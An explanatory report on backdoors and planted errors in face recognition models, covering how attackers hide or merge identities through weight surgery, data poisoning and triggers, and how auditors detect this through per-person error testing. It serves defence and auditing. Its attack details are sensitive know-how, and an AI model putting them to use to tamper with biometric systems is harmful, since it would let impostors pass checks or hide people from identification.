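# Detecting backdoors and targeted errors in face recognition models

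## How face recognition models work and how they can be tampered with

A face recognition model is a neural network that turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, so that software can decide whether two photographs show the same person. Phones use such models to unlock the screen, border gates to compare a traveller with a passport photograph, and police forces to search photograph collections for a suspect. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests models that developers submit, and the best make few mistakes. According to Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a vendor's summary of NIST's results as of October 2026, the most accurate model failed to match a visa photograph with a border photograph of the same person 0.14% of the time.

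A model's average accuracy does not show how often it fails on any one person. Someone with access to a model can make it fail on a few chosen people, or only when a person shows a secret pattern, while barely changing the average. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) altered a model to hide ten celebrities, one at a time. The altered model failed to match two photographs of the hidden celebrity at least 97% of the time, while its accuracy on other people usually fell by less than 0.05%.

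### From photograph to match decision

A deployed face recognition system runs several programs in sequence. In the typical system that Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) describe in *SoK*, a 640 by 640 pixel camera image first goes to a face detector. This network outputs a box around each face and the coordinates of five landmarks, such as the eyes. Alignment software then rotates, scales and crops the face so that the eyes are always in the same two positions. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, report that extra alignment raised the accuracy of Google's FaceNet model from 98.87% to 99.63% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set of 13,233 photographs.

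The next step is the presentation-attack check, also called antispoofing. A second network classifies the face as a live person or as a printed photograph, a replayed video or a mask. *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms* (Unnervik, 2024) explains that a model that recognises a person well will also recognise that person's printed picture. This is useful in software that tags photographs, but without the antispoofing check, someone could open a face recognition lock with a picture of its owner.

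If the face passes, the feature extractor takes a 112 by 112 pixel crop and outputs the embedding, a list of 512 numbers. In the narrow sense, "face recognition model" means this extractor, and most research on tampering concerns it. When a person enrols, the system stores their embedding in a database. When someone later claims to be that person, the system computes a new embedding and compares it with the stored one.

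The extractor learns from large collections of labelled photographs. Training adjusts its weights, the tens of millions of numbers that determine its output, so that photographs of one person yield similar embeddings and photographs of different people yield dissimilar ones. One widely used training method is ArcFace (Deng, 2018). It gives the network an extra final layer that holds a direction for each person in the training data, and requires each embedding to be closer to its own person's direction than to anyone else's by at least a fixed angle, the margin. Engineers remove this layer before deployment. The remaining model's embeddings of one person cluster tightly around their average direction, the centroid, with wide gaps between people.

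The usual way to compare two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in a and b, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths makes the cosine depend only on the embeddings' directions. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

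This example uses invented embeddings with two numbers instead of 512. A traveller's stored embedding is (3, 4), and a new photograph of the traveller gives (4, 3). Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the products gives 12 + 12 = 24. Each embedding has length 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A stranger's photograph gives (5, 0), whose cosine similarity with the stored embedding is 15/25 = 0.60. With a match threshold of 0.70, the system accepts the traveller and rejects the stranger. It would accept both at a threshold of 0.50 and reject both at 0.97. Some systems measure distance instead of similarity and accept a pair when the distance is below the threshold.

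Two error rates describe this trade-off. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of image pairs of different people that the system wrongly matches. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of image pairs of the same person that it fails to match. A stricter threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, so neither figure means much without the other. Operators usually set the FMR first. In 2023, Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* described a revision of NIST's identity guidelines that tightened the required FMR from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

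NIST's visa-to-border test is far stricter. The 0.14% was measured at an FMR of one in a million, where the median developer's model reached 0.78%. Image quality also affects error rates. When NIST compared border photographs with pictures from unattended kiosks, at a laxer FMR of 1 in 100,000, the best model had an FNMR of 3.34% and the median 13.17%, according to Neurotechnology. An untampered model can therefore reject a genuine traveller at a kiosk quite often, so a single rejection is weak evidence of tampering. Many models also make more errors on Black people, women, East Asians and older people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. An auditor has to distinguish a planted error from these ordinary ones.

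### Verification, search and unfamiliar faces

In one-to-one verification, a face recognition system compares one face with one claimed identity, as at a passport gate. In a gallery search, the system compares one face with many stored ones, such as all the mugshots a police force holds, and returns no match, a single match or a list of candidates for a person to examine.

Searching a gallery creates more chances for error than comparing two faces. At an FMR of one in a million, comparing the face of someone who isn't enrolled with a gallery of a million people produces about one false match on average. For this reason, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) reports separate error rates for search, where the false positive rate depends on the number of people enrolled.

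The same fault can have opposite consequences in the two settings. If a model cannot match two photographs of a certain man, a passport gate rejects him, while a camera system searching for him fails to identify him. He has a reason to complain only in the first case.

Both uses depend on open-set recognition, which means recognizing people who were not in the training data. A border agency cannot retrain its model for every new passport and does not need to, because the extractor produces an embedding for any face. In closed-set recognition, the model keeps its final layer, which outputs a score for each person on a fixed list, and chooses among them.

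Deployed systems are open-set, but much of the research on backdoors has studied closed-set models. Of eight earlier attacks that Unnervik tabulated, one used a fully open-set configuration and two used a partly open-set one. A major reason is convenience, since he found that closed-set models train much faster and need less adjustment, while open-set models are more fragile. The public software tools for backdoor research also offer little support for face recognition.

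Several well-known detection methods go through a model's list of output names and check, for each name, whether some small pattern would push every image towards it. An extractor that outputs only embeddings has no such list. Unnervik compared eleven detection methods, two of them his own, and found no open-set evaluation for any of the other nine. Good results from those nine may not carry over to a border gate.

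### Backdoors and targeted errors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a model and that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Usually a trigger activates it, such as a pattern, object or facial change. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) studied natural-looking triggers such as green sunglasses or a red hat.

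Unnervik gives an example in which the trigger is a checkerboard in the corner of a picture. Without the checkerboard, the system recognises a woman as herself, and her embedding is far from a certain man's. Adding it brings the distance between the two embeddings below the threshold of 0.25, so the system accepts her as him. This is called a one-to-one backdoor because the trigger works for one chosen impostor; the term is unrelated to one-to-one verification. In an all-to-one backdoor, the trigger works for anyone who shows it.

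A backdoor requires a change to the model, unlike two other ways of fooling a face recognition system. In a presentation attack, someone holds a fake face up to the camera. In an adversarial attack, someone computes a pattern that confuses an unmodified model. Because a backdoor changes the model, an auditor can look for it before any attack takes place. Changing the model also lets the attacker choose an innocent-looking trigger, such as a moustache or ordinary glasses, that a presentation-attack check is unlikely to stop.

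A targeted error is a planted mistake on ordinary photographs of one or a few chosen people, and it needs no trigger. Zehavi and colleagues, who count such errors among backdoors, define two types. A shattered class stops the model from matching images of one person with each other, which can hide that person from a camera network or prevent the police from linking two sightings. Merged classes make the model match two different people, so one can travel on the other's passport. The researchers produced both by weight surgery, a direct edit of the model's last layer.

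Two measures describe how well such an alteration works. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that produce the planted error. Benign accuracy is the model's accuracy on people and images the attacker did not choose, and a careful attacker keeps it almost unchanged.

The success rates of these attacks are familiar error rates computed on a small part of the data. For a shattered class, the attack success rate is the FNMR of a single person. For merged classes, it is the FMR of a single pair of people. For an all-to-one backdoor, Le Roux and colleagues compute it as the FMR among different people who all wear the trigger. In some of their models it reached 100%, while error rates on ordinary faces stayed close to those of clean models. An auditor who tested the affected people, or the sunglasses that act as the trigger, would see the error at once, but it is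 hard to know which people or triggers to test.

### Where someone can alter a model

Few organisations build a face recognition model from start to finish. Unnervik describes a common sequence in which one institution collects face images from the web and labels them automatically. A second downloads the collection, trains a model on it and publishes the result. A third downloads the model, runs some performance tests and puts it to use. Hosting companies and cloud providers may also be involved between these steps, and each participant has an opportunity to interfere.

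The earliest chance to tamper with a model is in its training data, where a malicious supplier can add altered or mislabelled images, known as data poisoning. Large datasets help to conceal these images. MS-Celeb-1M, an academic dataset, contains ten million images of about 100,000 people, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that collections of this size are hard to audit or correct. Le Roux and colleagues showed that an attacker can create an all-to-one backdoor by poisoning the data, without controlling the training. They also found that a backdoor in the face detector or the presentation-attack check could compromise the whole system, even if the extractor is clean.

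An outside company that trains the model has more power, since it controls both the data and the training procedure. An employee of the developer with access to either also has more power. An attacker can also alter a finished model before it reaches the user. Zehavi and colleagues consider an attacker who downloads a popular public model, alters it and uploads it again as an improved version. The claim would sound plausible because the attack changes only the last layer, and engineers often retrain only that layer to adapt a public model to a new task.

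Nobody knows how often any of this happens. In 2024 Unnervik knew of no case outside research in which someone had hidden a backdoor in a model's weights, but he suspected that backdoored weights might already be in circulation, though no one had been able to prove it. The lack of known cases is weak reassurance because there is no reliable way to detect such backdoors. By then, security researchers had found around a hundred models on the sharing site Hugging Face that carried malicious program code, but that is a different problem, for which ordinary security tools exist.

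### What an auditor may hold

An auditor with black-box access can only submit images to the model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes between image and embedding. With either kind of access, an auditor may also have any combination of training data, a second model for comparison, and photographs of the people an attacker might choose.

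| What the auditor holds | What it allows | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Measuring match decisions, and sometimes scores or embeddings | A customer of an online recognition service |
| Weights | Inspecting layers, recording activations, searching for triggers | A company that downloaded the model |
| Training data | Looking for altered or mislabelled images | The developer |
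| The original model, or another reference model | Comparing weights or outputs | A buyer who knows which public model the supplier started from |
| Photographs of the people at risk | Measuring FNMR for each person and FMR for each pair | A passport office or an employer |

Some of these assets are less reliable than they look. A supplier who poisoned the training data can remove the poisoned images before handing it over, and the auditor cannot tell that they are missing. An original model helps only if it has not been tampered with.

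Of the eleven detection methods that Unnervik compared, eight require white-box access, three require training data and two require clean reference networks. He did not consider whether the methods require photographs of particular people. This is understandable because most of them look for triggers, which usually work no matter who is in the auditor's test images. A targeted error, however, appears only on photographs of the affected people.

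NIST, by contrast, tests submitted software as a black box but has photographs of more than a million people. Even so, its headline figures would not expose a targeted error. In a test with 100,000 people who each contribute equally, complete failure on one of them raises the overall FNMR by 0.001 percentage points, while the gap between the best and median models in the visa-to-border test is 0.64 points. A company that has downloaded a model can read every weight, but it may have no photograph of the person the attacker chose and no idea who that person is.

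## How an error can be confined to a few people

A face recognition model gives each person a separate region of embedding space, so someone can distort one region and leave the others almost unchanged. Zehavi and colleagues relied on this when they hid ten celebrities with weight surgery, an edit to the model's last layer. Weight surgery requires no retraining, and its effects follow from simple geometry.

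Embeddings of 512 numbers can give a great many people well-separated directions, because two random directions in 512 dimensions are almost perpendicular. Their cosine is typically about 1/√512, or 0.04, above or below zero. In FaceNet, the model that Zehavi and colleagues altered, each person's images form a narrow cone of directions, and the cones of different people are nearly at right angles.

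### Removing one direction scatters one person

The embeddings can be pictured as points on a globe, with all the images of one person, the target, around the north pole. Removing the polar direction flattens the globe onto the plane of the equator. The target's images land close to the centre, on every side of it. Cosine similarity depends only on direction from the centre, so images that used to point the same way now point in all directions. In 512 dimensions, almost everyone else's images are near the equator and hardly move.

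Zehavi and colleagues illustrated this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits and has embeddings of only three numbers. When they removed the direction of one digit, that digit's images spread around a whole circle, while the images of each of the other digits stayed fairly close together.

The size of the effect depends on latitude. An embedding's latitude φ is its angle above or below the equator, so sin φ is its cosine similarity with the removed direction. Let P stand for the removal, and let v₁ and v₂ be two embeddings of length 1 at the same latitude. Then:

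1 − cos(v₁, v₂) = cos²φ · (1 − cos(Pv₁, Pv₂))

Each embedding splits into a height, sin φ, and a horizontal part of length cos φ. The cosine of the original pair is therefore sin²φ + cos²φ · cos(Pv₁, Pv₂), and subtracting this from 1 gives the relation. Removing the height thus divides the dissimilarity of a pair, 1 − cos, by cos²φ. Near the equator cos²φ is almost 1 and the dissimilarity barely changes, but near the pole cos²φ is small and the dissimilarity grows several times over.

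Suppose that any two photographs of the target have a cosine similarity of 0.70. If there are many photographs, each has a cosine similarity of about √0.70, or 0.84, with their centroid. If the centroid's direction is removed, sin²φ is 0.70 and cos²φ is 0.30. The dissimilarity of a pair then rises from 0.30 to 0.30/0.30 = 1, so the similarity falls to 0, which is about the similarity between photographs of two different people.

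For an unrelated person, sin²φ averages 1/512 and cos²φ is about 0.998. If two photographs of this person also start with a similarity of 0.70, their dissimilarity rises from 0.30 to 0.3006 and their similarity falls to 0.699. Such a small drop would change very few match decisions.

| Pair of photographs | cos²φ | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target on two occasions | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
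| An unrelated person on two occasions | 0.998 | 0.70 | 0.699 |
| A person whose images have a cosine of 0.3 with the removed direction | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The target in two nearly identical video frames | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The third row shows that similarity scores also fall slightly for people whose embeddings resemble the target's, so a few of their borderline matches may fail.

The last row shows that two nearly identical pictures of the target still match. *Damnatio Memoriae* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason for this. A network's output can change only so much between two almost identical inputs, so the outputs for frames from one recording tend to stay similar even in a model altered to separate them. An auditor who tested a person with consecutive video frames could therefore miss a shattered class, so the test needs photographs from separate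 occasions.

The relation is exact only when both embeddings have the same height. The heights of two random directions in 512 dimensions differ by at most about 0.06 on average, so the error is small.

### Removing a difference merges two people

To merge two people, weight surgery removes the difference between their centroids. This is like turning the globe until one centroid is directly above the other, then flattening it so that both land on the same point. Most other people are again close to the equator and stay apart.

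The two people themselves lie away from the equator, one at latitude 45° north and the other at 45° south if their centroids are perpendicular. At these latitudes cos²φ is one half, so the removal roughly doubles the dissimilarity between photographs of the same person. The two cones now overlap, but the merged cone is wider than either was before.

In the example with similarities of 0.70, the photographs are spread around their centroids and lie at about 36° instead of 45°. The similarity between two photographs of the same person falls from 0.70 to 0.54, and the similarity between a photograph of one person and a photograph of the other rises from 0 to 0.54. At a match threshold of 0.50, the model accepts each person as the other. At 0.60, it typically rejects both kinds of pair, including two photographs of the same person.

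Zehavi and colleagues reduced this widening by also stretching the embedding space along the direction the two people now share. In the ideal case, stretching restores the similarity to 0.70. More stretching makes the merge more reliable but distorts everyone else's embeddings more, which lowers benign accuracy.

An imperfect merge could therefore make the false match rate (FMR) far too high for one pair of people, and it may also raise the false non-match rate (FNMR) for each of them. An auditor who has photographs of the victim but not of the impostor can still check for a raised FNMR.

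### What the experiments found

Zehavi and colleagues tested weight surgery on two versions of FaceNet with the same architecture, one trained on the photograph collection VGGFace2 and the other on CASIA-WebFace. The attacked people came from a third collection, Pins Face Recognition. For each attack, the researchers computed the edit from a random 90% of a person's photographs and measured its success on the remaining 10%, so high success means that the error extends to photographs that weren't used to compute the edit.

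The benign accuracy figures come from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which has 3,000 pairs of images of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people, and from SLLFW, a harder variant in which the two people in each mismatched pair look alike. The match threshold was the one that gave the highest accuracy on nine tenths of the pairs, and the remaining tenth was used for testing. Each figure below is an average over 100 attacks on randomly chosen people.

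| Training data and test set | Benign accuracy before | After shattering one person | Shattering success | After merging two people | Merging success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, LFW | 99.35% | 99.32% | 97.41% | 99.30% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace, LFW | 98.30% | 98.33% | 97.67% | 98.33% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2, SLLFW | 94.85% | 94.69% | 99.48% | 94.66% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace, SLLFW | 92.75% | 92.68% | 99.53% | 92.74% | 67.52% |

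In the first row, shattering one person lowers benign accuracy by 0.03 percentage points, or about two of the 6,000 test pairs. In the second row, accuracy rises slightly. Both changes are too small to reveal tampering.

SLLFW pairs different people who look alike, so its most accurate threshold is stricter than LFW's. The stricter threshold makes it easier to keep images of the target apart, which raises shattering success above 99%. It also rejects more pairs from the widened merged cone, which lowers merging success to as little as 67.5%. A passport gate that allows one false match in a million needs a much stricter threshold than the one that maximises accuracy on LFW. At that threshold, merging would probably succeed less often and shattering should succeed at least as often, but these experiments did not test such thresholds.

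The ten celebrities were meant to be hard to hide, since they have the most photographs in the Pins collection and celebrities are common in training data. The success rate was still between 97.0% and 98.3% for each of them. By comparison, the clean model's FNMR on LFW could be at most 1.3%, even if all its errors were missed matches. Some of the remaining 2% to 3% of pairs may still match because the photographs are so alike, as in the video example.

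People who look different are no harder to merge. The altered model matched Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson 98.5% of the time and Barack Obama with Elon Musk 98.3% of the time, both above the 94.8% average for random pairs. This fits the geometry, because the removal brings the two people's centroids together however far apart they were.

A single model can hold several of these errors, so an auditor who finds one can't assume it is the only one. Zehavi and colleagues hid all ten celebrities in one model by repeating the edit, as ten independent attackers might. Success rates stayed between 96.4% and 97.8%, and benign accuracy fell from 99.35% to 98.87%, a drop of about 29 of the 6,000 test pairs. When they merged four pairs of celebrities in one model, success rates were between 97.9% and 99.1%, and benign accuracy was 98.98%.

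Each removal uses up one of the 512 dimensions, and the damage to other people accumulates. By the relation above, removing ten directions lowers an average person's similarity from 0.70 to about 0.694. Similarity will fall much more for the few people whose embeddings are close to a combination of the removed directions, which makes them harder to recognise too.

The attacker needs the model's weights and some photographs of the targets, but not the training data, the match threshold or the list of people the system will enrol. The altered model has the same layers and the same number of weights as before. A test of the last layer's rank can reveal the missing direction, although the researchers also describe a variant that evades this test.

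The edit also leaves every earlier layer unchanged. In FaceNet, images of the same person already cluster in the inputs to the last layer. An auditor with white-box access and photographs of a suspected target could check whether that person's images cluster tightly there but scatter in the final embeddings. This would suggest a planted error rather than a face that is hard for the model to recognize.

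### Other ways to alter the weights

Before weight surgery, another attack had already given one person another's identity without a trigger. In *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, Dumford and Scheirer (2018) searched for harmful changes by randomly altering a small share of the weights in the first layer of a ResNet-50 network that extracts embeddings of 2,048 numbers. After each change, they measured how often the model accepted a chosen impostor as a chosen target and how accurate it remained on everyone else.

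The experiment covered 150 pairs of impostor and target, with 300 to 400 attempts for each pair. A result counted as plausible if the model accepted the impostor more than 15% of the time while its accuracy on other inputs stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original. This criterion was met for 38% of the pairs. For 15% of the pairs, the acceptance rate was at least 40%, which counted as a success, and a few models reached about 75%.

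Weight surgery is faster and more precise than Dumford and Scheirer's earlier method. A few hundred attempts with their method took 12 to 18 hours on graphics processors, whereas weight surgery takes almost no time. Zehavi and colleagues put the earlier method's average success rate at about 37%, compared with 94.8% for merging classes by weight surgery in the most similar setting. In that setting, weight surgery lowered benign accuracy by only 0.05 points, so an auditor who knows the original model's accuracy has a better chance of noticing the older attack.

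The two attacks also differ in direction. When two classes are merged, either person can pass as the other. Dumford and Scheirer compared a new photograph with the average of 100 enrolled ones and aimed only to have the impostor accepted as the target. Their attack does not require the target to be able to pass as the impostor.

Dumford and Scheirer suggest checking the model file against a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the file that changes if any part of the file does. This can expose a change made after installation, but an intruder who controls the operating system can direct the check to a saved copy of the original file. The check also fails if the supplier altered the model before delivery, because the buyer's hash will match the altered file.

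A more recent method hides far more people at once. Öztürk and colleagues wanted a model to forget people who ask not to be recognised, which data-protection law may require. Deleting their photographs and retraining isn't enough for an open-set model, so the researchers gave a trained model further training that pushes apart the images of the chosen people. The model was a modern extractor with 512-number embeddings, trained on 100,000 people with CosFace, a method similar to ArcFace. The researchers chose 1,000 people in one experiment and 5,000 in another, none in the original training data.

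All the methods that acted directly on the embeddings made the chosen people nearly unidentifiable. The researchers distinguish weak from strong forgetting. In weak forgetting, two images of the same person score below the match threshold but still higher than images of two different people. In strong forgetting, they score about the same as images of two different people. Only one method achieved strong forgetting, and only when at least one of the two images had been used to alter the model.

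In a black-box test, an auditor can distinguish weak from strong forgetting if the model returns similarity scores, because weak forgetting produces an unusual group of scores between those of matching people and those of strangers. If the model returns only match decisions, the two look the same. A positive finding does not prove bad intent, since a shattered class may result from a lawful request.

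### Triggers and master faces

Most research on backdoors concerns triggers. An all-to-one backdoor usually needs two people who wear the trigger. In the version that Le Roux and colleagues studied, an insider enrols while wearing the trigger, and the system later accepts anyone else who wears it as the insider. The model maps any face with the trigger to a region of embedding space reserved for it, so testing the wearer against ordinary photographs of other people may not reveal the backdoor.

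In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found that backdoors designed for closed-set models work in simple classification but perform poorly in open-set recognition. They designed a new loss function, the quantity that training minimises, to plant backdoors in open-set models, and tested it with both physical and digital triggers. To use it, an attacker has to control the training, not just poison the data.

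A master face backdoor lets one attacker pass as many different people. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, planted one that responds to the attacker's own ordinary face. In three of their models, each with one of the researchers as the attacker, they poisoned 3% of the training pairs. A single photograph of the attacker then matched between 85% and 98% of the people in LFW, and with three attempts the figure was about 99%. A clean model matched the same photographs with fewer than 2% of people. The backdoored models were 93.2% to 94.4% accurate on ordinary pairs, compared with 94.5% for the clean model.

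Guo and colleagues used a network that computes the differences between two images' features and passes them to further layers, which learn to decide whether the faces match. It does not compare embeddings by cosine. The researchers left the feature extractor unchanged, so the backdoor is in those further layers, and an audit of the extractor alone would miss it.

The attack is much harder on extractors whose embeddings are compared by cosine similarity. Le Roux and colleagues tried to make a face with a trigger match many ordinary faces, and their success rate never exceeded 15.2%. A geometric limit may explain this. If the enrolled people's embeddings are all perpendicular to each other, the squares of one embedding's cosines with all of them add up to at most 1. At a threshold of 0.50, each match adds at least 0.25 to that sum, so one face can match at most four people. For one face to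 match more, the embeddings of different people would have to be closer together, which harms the model's ordinary accuracy. The attack succeeded most often on the models that had trained least well, which is consistent with this explanation.

When both photographs carried the trigger, the failed master-face models whose poisoned images had shuffled identity labels still matched different people 95.5% to 100% of the time. They worked as all-to-one backdoors, although the attacker had trained them for master-face attacks. An auditor who suspects a particular trigger should therefore test it on one photograph of a pair and also on both.

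The master key of Guo and colleagues needs no accessory, so it is in effect a targeted error. A company could test photographs of every employee and still miss it, because the attacker may be someone the company has never enrolled.

| Kind of alteration | What activates it | Poisoned training data? | Trace it could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered class by weight surgery | Two ordinary photographs of the target from separate occasions | No | Very high FNMR for one person; a missing direction in the last layer |
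| Merged classes by weight surgery | Ordinary photographs of the two chosen people | No | Very high FMR for one pair, perhaps a raised FNMR for both people; a missing direction in the last layer |
| Forgetting by further training (Öztürk and colleagues) | Ordinary photographs of any chosen person from separate occasions | No, but the alteration uses photographs of the chosen people | High FNMR for those people; unusual intermediate scores if forgetting is weak |
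| Random weight changes (Dumford and Scheirer) | The impostor's ordinary face, compared with the target's enrolled embedding | No | High FMR for one pair; a changed file hash; sometimes a visible loss of accuracy |
| One-to-one backdoor | A trigger worn by one chosen impostor | Usually | Poisoned images; a match that appears only with the trigger |
| All-to-one backdoor | A trigger worn by anyone, often at enrolment too | Usually | Poisoned images; matches between different people who wear the trigger |
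| Master face without a trigger (Guo and colleagues) | The attacker's ordinary face, compared with anyone's | Yes | One person who matches almost everyone; altered decision layers |
| Master face with a trigger (Le Roux and colleagues) | A trigger on one photograph, compared with ordinary faces | Yes | Poisoned images; in some models, near-certain matches when both photographs carry the trigger |

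## Testing accuracy person by person

The most direct way to find a targeted error is to measure a model's error rates separately for each person. The auditor computes the FNMR of each person, which is very high for the target of a shattered class, and the FMR of each pair of people, which is very high for merged classes. Black-box access is enough, but the auditor needs several photographs of each person from separate occasions, and the main difficulty is knowing which people to test.

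An overall score hides both errors. If two of LFW's 6,000 pairs show the target of a shattered class and both fail, accuracy falls by 0.033 percentage points. For a model with 99.35% accuracy, the standard error of a score measured on 6,000 independent pairs is √(0.9935 × 0.0065 / 6,000), or about 0.10 points, so chance variation is about three times as large as the effect of the planted error.

The target usually will not be in the test set. LFW covers only 5,749 people, and anyone with only one photograph cannot appear in a same-person pair. When Zehavi and colleagues attacked randomly chosen people, they left out everyone who appears in LFW, so that benign accuracy would measure only the effect on others. Likewise, when a buyer checks a model on LFW, the score usually includes no pair that shows the target.

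### How many photographs one person needs

Once the auditor tests the right person, a few pairs are enough to detect the attack. If a clean model rejects 2% of same-person pairs, the probability that five independent pairs all fail is 0.02⁵, or about one in 300 million. A model altered by weight surgery rejects about 97% of the target's pairs, so all five fail with probability 0.97⁵, or about 86%. Requiring only four failures out of five raises the chance of detection to about 99% and still keeps false alarms very rare.

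| Independent pairs per person | Rule for flagging a person | Expected false alarms among a million unaffected people | Chance of flagging the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It fails | 20,000 | 97% |
| 2 | Both fail | 400 | 94% |
| 3 | All fail | 8 | 91% |
| 5 | All fail | 0.003 | 86% |
| 5 | At least four fail | 0.8 | 99% |

These figures hold only if the pairs are independent, meaning that the result for one pair gives no information about the others. Pairs that share a photograph are not independent. If 1% of photographs are too poor to use, and a pair fails whenever either photograph is poor, about 2% of pairs fail, as before. But if the auditor compares one passport photograph with five new ones, all five comparisons fail whenever the passport photograph is poor. This happens 1% of the time, about three million times as often as the calculation for independent pairs predicts. Using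 ten different photographs for the five pairs avoids this problem.

Test sets often contain far more pairs than photographs. Le Roux and colleagues built one from 2,048 images of live faces, eight for each of 256 people. Eight photographs form 28 pairs, which gives 7,168 same-person pairs. However, each person's photographs form at most four pairs with no photograph in common. Each photograph also appears in 2,040 of the 2,088,960 different-person pairs. An auditor can use every pair to estimate an error rate, but the number of people and photographs limits how precise the estimate is.

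Separate photographs of a person can also all fail for the same reason. He may have grown a beard since his older pictures, or the new ones may all come from one camera in a badly lit spot. Using pictures from different days and cameras reduces this risk.

### People who are naturally hard to recognise

Error rates differ between people even in a clean model. Biometrics researchers call this variation the biometric menagerie and name its types after animals. Goats are people the system often fails to match with themselves, lambs are easy to impersonate, and wolves match many other people. A shattered class turns its target into an extreme goat, and a master face backdoor turns the attacker into a wolf.

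Goats, the people a model often fails to match, cause many more false alarms than chance does. If 1,000 people in a million have an FNMR of 50%, perhaps because their faces have changed or their photographs are poor, five independent pairs will all fail for about 1 in 32 of them. The strictest rule in the table therefore flags about 31 people instead of almost none. The rule that requires at least four failures out of five flags about 190.

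Poor photographs also make repeated failures more likely. The median model in NIST's border-to-kiosk comparison had an FNMR of 13.17%. At that rate, about 40 people in a million would fail five independent comparisons in a row, even if everyone were equally easy to recognise. The auditor should therefore take the baseline from photographs of the same kind, and preferably from people of similar age and background.

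The auditor should therefore examine a flagged person more closely. New photographs taken in good light should improve accuracy for someone whose old pictures were poor, but they won't for the target of a shattered class. If the model returns similarity scores, the auditor can check whether two photographs of the flagged person score higher than photographs of two different people. They often still will for a goat, but may not for a shattered class. The auditor can also run the same photographs through another model, an idea extended by the defence known as model pairing.

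The labels on the photographs need checking too. If photographs of two people are filed under one name, a correct model will reject many of the supposed same-person pairs. Looking at the photographs of the few flagged people will usually show whether they are mislabeled.

### How many people to test

An auditor who does not know the targets might test a random sample. If k targets are hidden in a population and the auditor tests a random fraction f of it, the chance that the sample includes at least one target is about:

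1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If three of 1,000,000 people are targets and the audit samples 10,000, f is 0.01 and the chance of sampling at least one target is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. In the other 97% of audits, the test misses all three targets, however many photographs it uses for each person.

| Targets among a million people | Chance that a random 10,000 include at least one | People to test for a 95% chance |
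|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 950,000 |
| 3 | 3% | 632,000 |
| 10 | 10% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 63% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 3,000 |

Random sampling therefore works for alterations that affect many people, such as making a model forget 1,000 people, which Öztürk and colleagues tested, but not for an error aimed at a few. If 10,000 randomly chosen people all pass, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the error affects fewer than about 300 people in a million.

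Two other strategies do better. One is to test the people an attacker has most reason to target. These might be wanted suspects for a police search system, or executives an impostor would want to imitate for an office door. A small test, with ten photographs of each of 200 such people, would expose a shattered class for any of them. The strategy's value depends on how well the auditor guesses the attacker's motives.

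The other strategy is to test everyone on file. This takes little computing, but few organisations hold ten photographs of each person from separate occasions. A passport office may have two, from successive passports, which make a single pair. At an FNMR of 2%, testing one pair per person would flag 20,000 people in a million, and the office would then need new photographs of them all. It could collect these gradually as people renew their passports or pass through gates.

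Even a complete test covers only people on file, and the attacker may have chosen a traveller whom the passport office has never photographed.

### Searching for merged people

Merged classes are harder to find because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people. A million people form 1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2, or about 5 × 10¹¹, pairs. With one photograph per person and an FMR of one in a million, a clean model produces about 500,000 innocent matches. A single merged pair would add at most one match to that list. ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (August 2026) described a search test with 12 million enrolled people, who form 7.2 × 10¹³ pairs. The same FMR would give 72 million innocent matches.

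The auditor can shorten the list by repeating the comparison with new photographs of each matching pair of people. If innocent matches were purely accidental, requiring two independent matches would cut the 500,000 to about 0.5. But requiring every comparison to match can miss an imperfect merge. If the altered model matches two thirds of photograph pairs of the merged people, three independent comparisons all match only 30% of the time, but at least two match 74% of the time. Requiring two matches out of three leaves about 1.5 accidental matches among the million people. This rule needs three photographs per person, and a graphics processor can compare all the pairs in minutes.

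Many innocent matches occur because some people really do look alike, with identical twins the extreme case. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022) tested algorithms submitted to NIST on 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins. They set each algorithm's threshold to give an FMR of 1 in 10,000 on mugshots of different people of the same sex. The results below are for five algorithms that were among the most accurate on ordinary mugshots, with an FNMR of about 0.2%.

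| Pair of people | FMR across the five algorithms |
|---|---|
| Unrelated people of the same sex | 0.01% (set by the threshold) |
| Fraternal twins of different sexes | 2.9% to 16.2% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78.3% to 84.8% |
| Identical twins | 99.5% to 99.6% |

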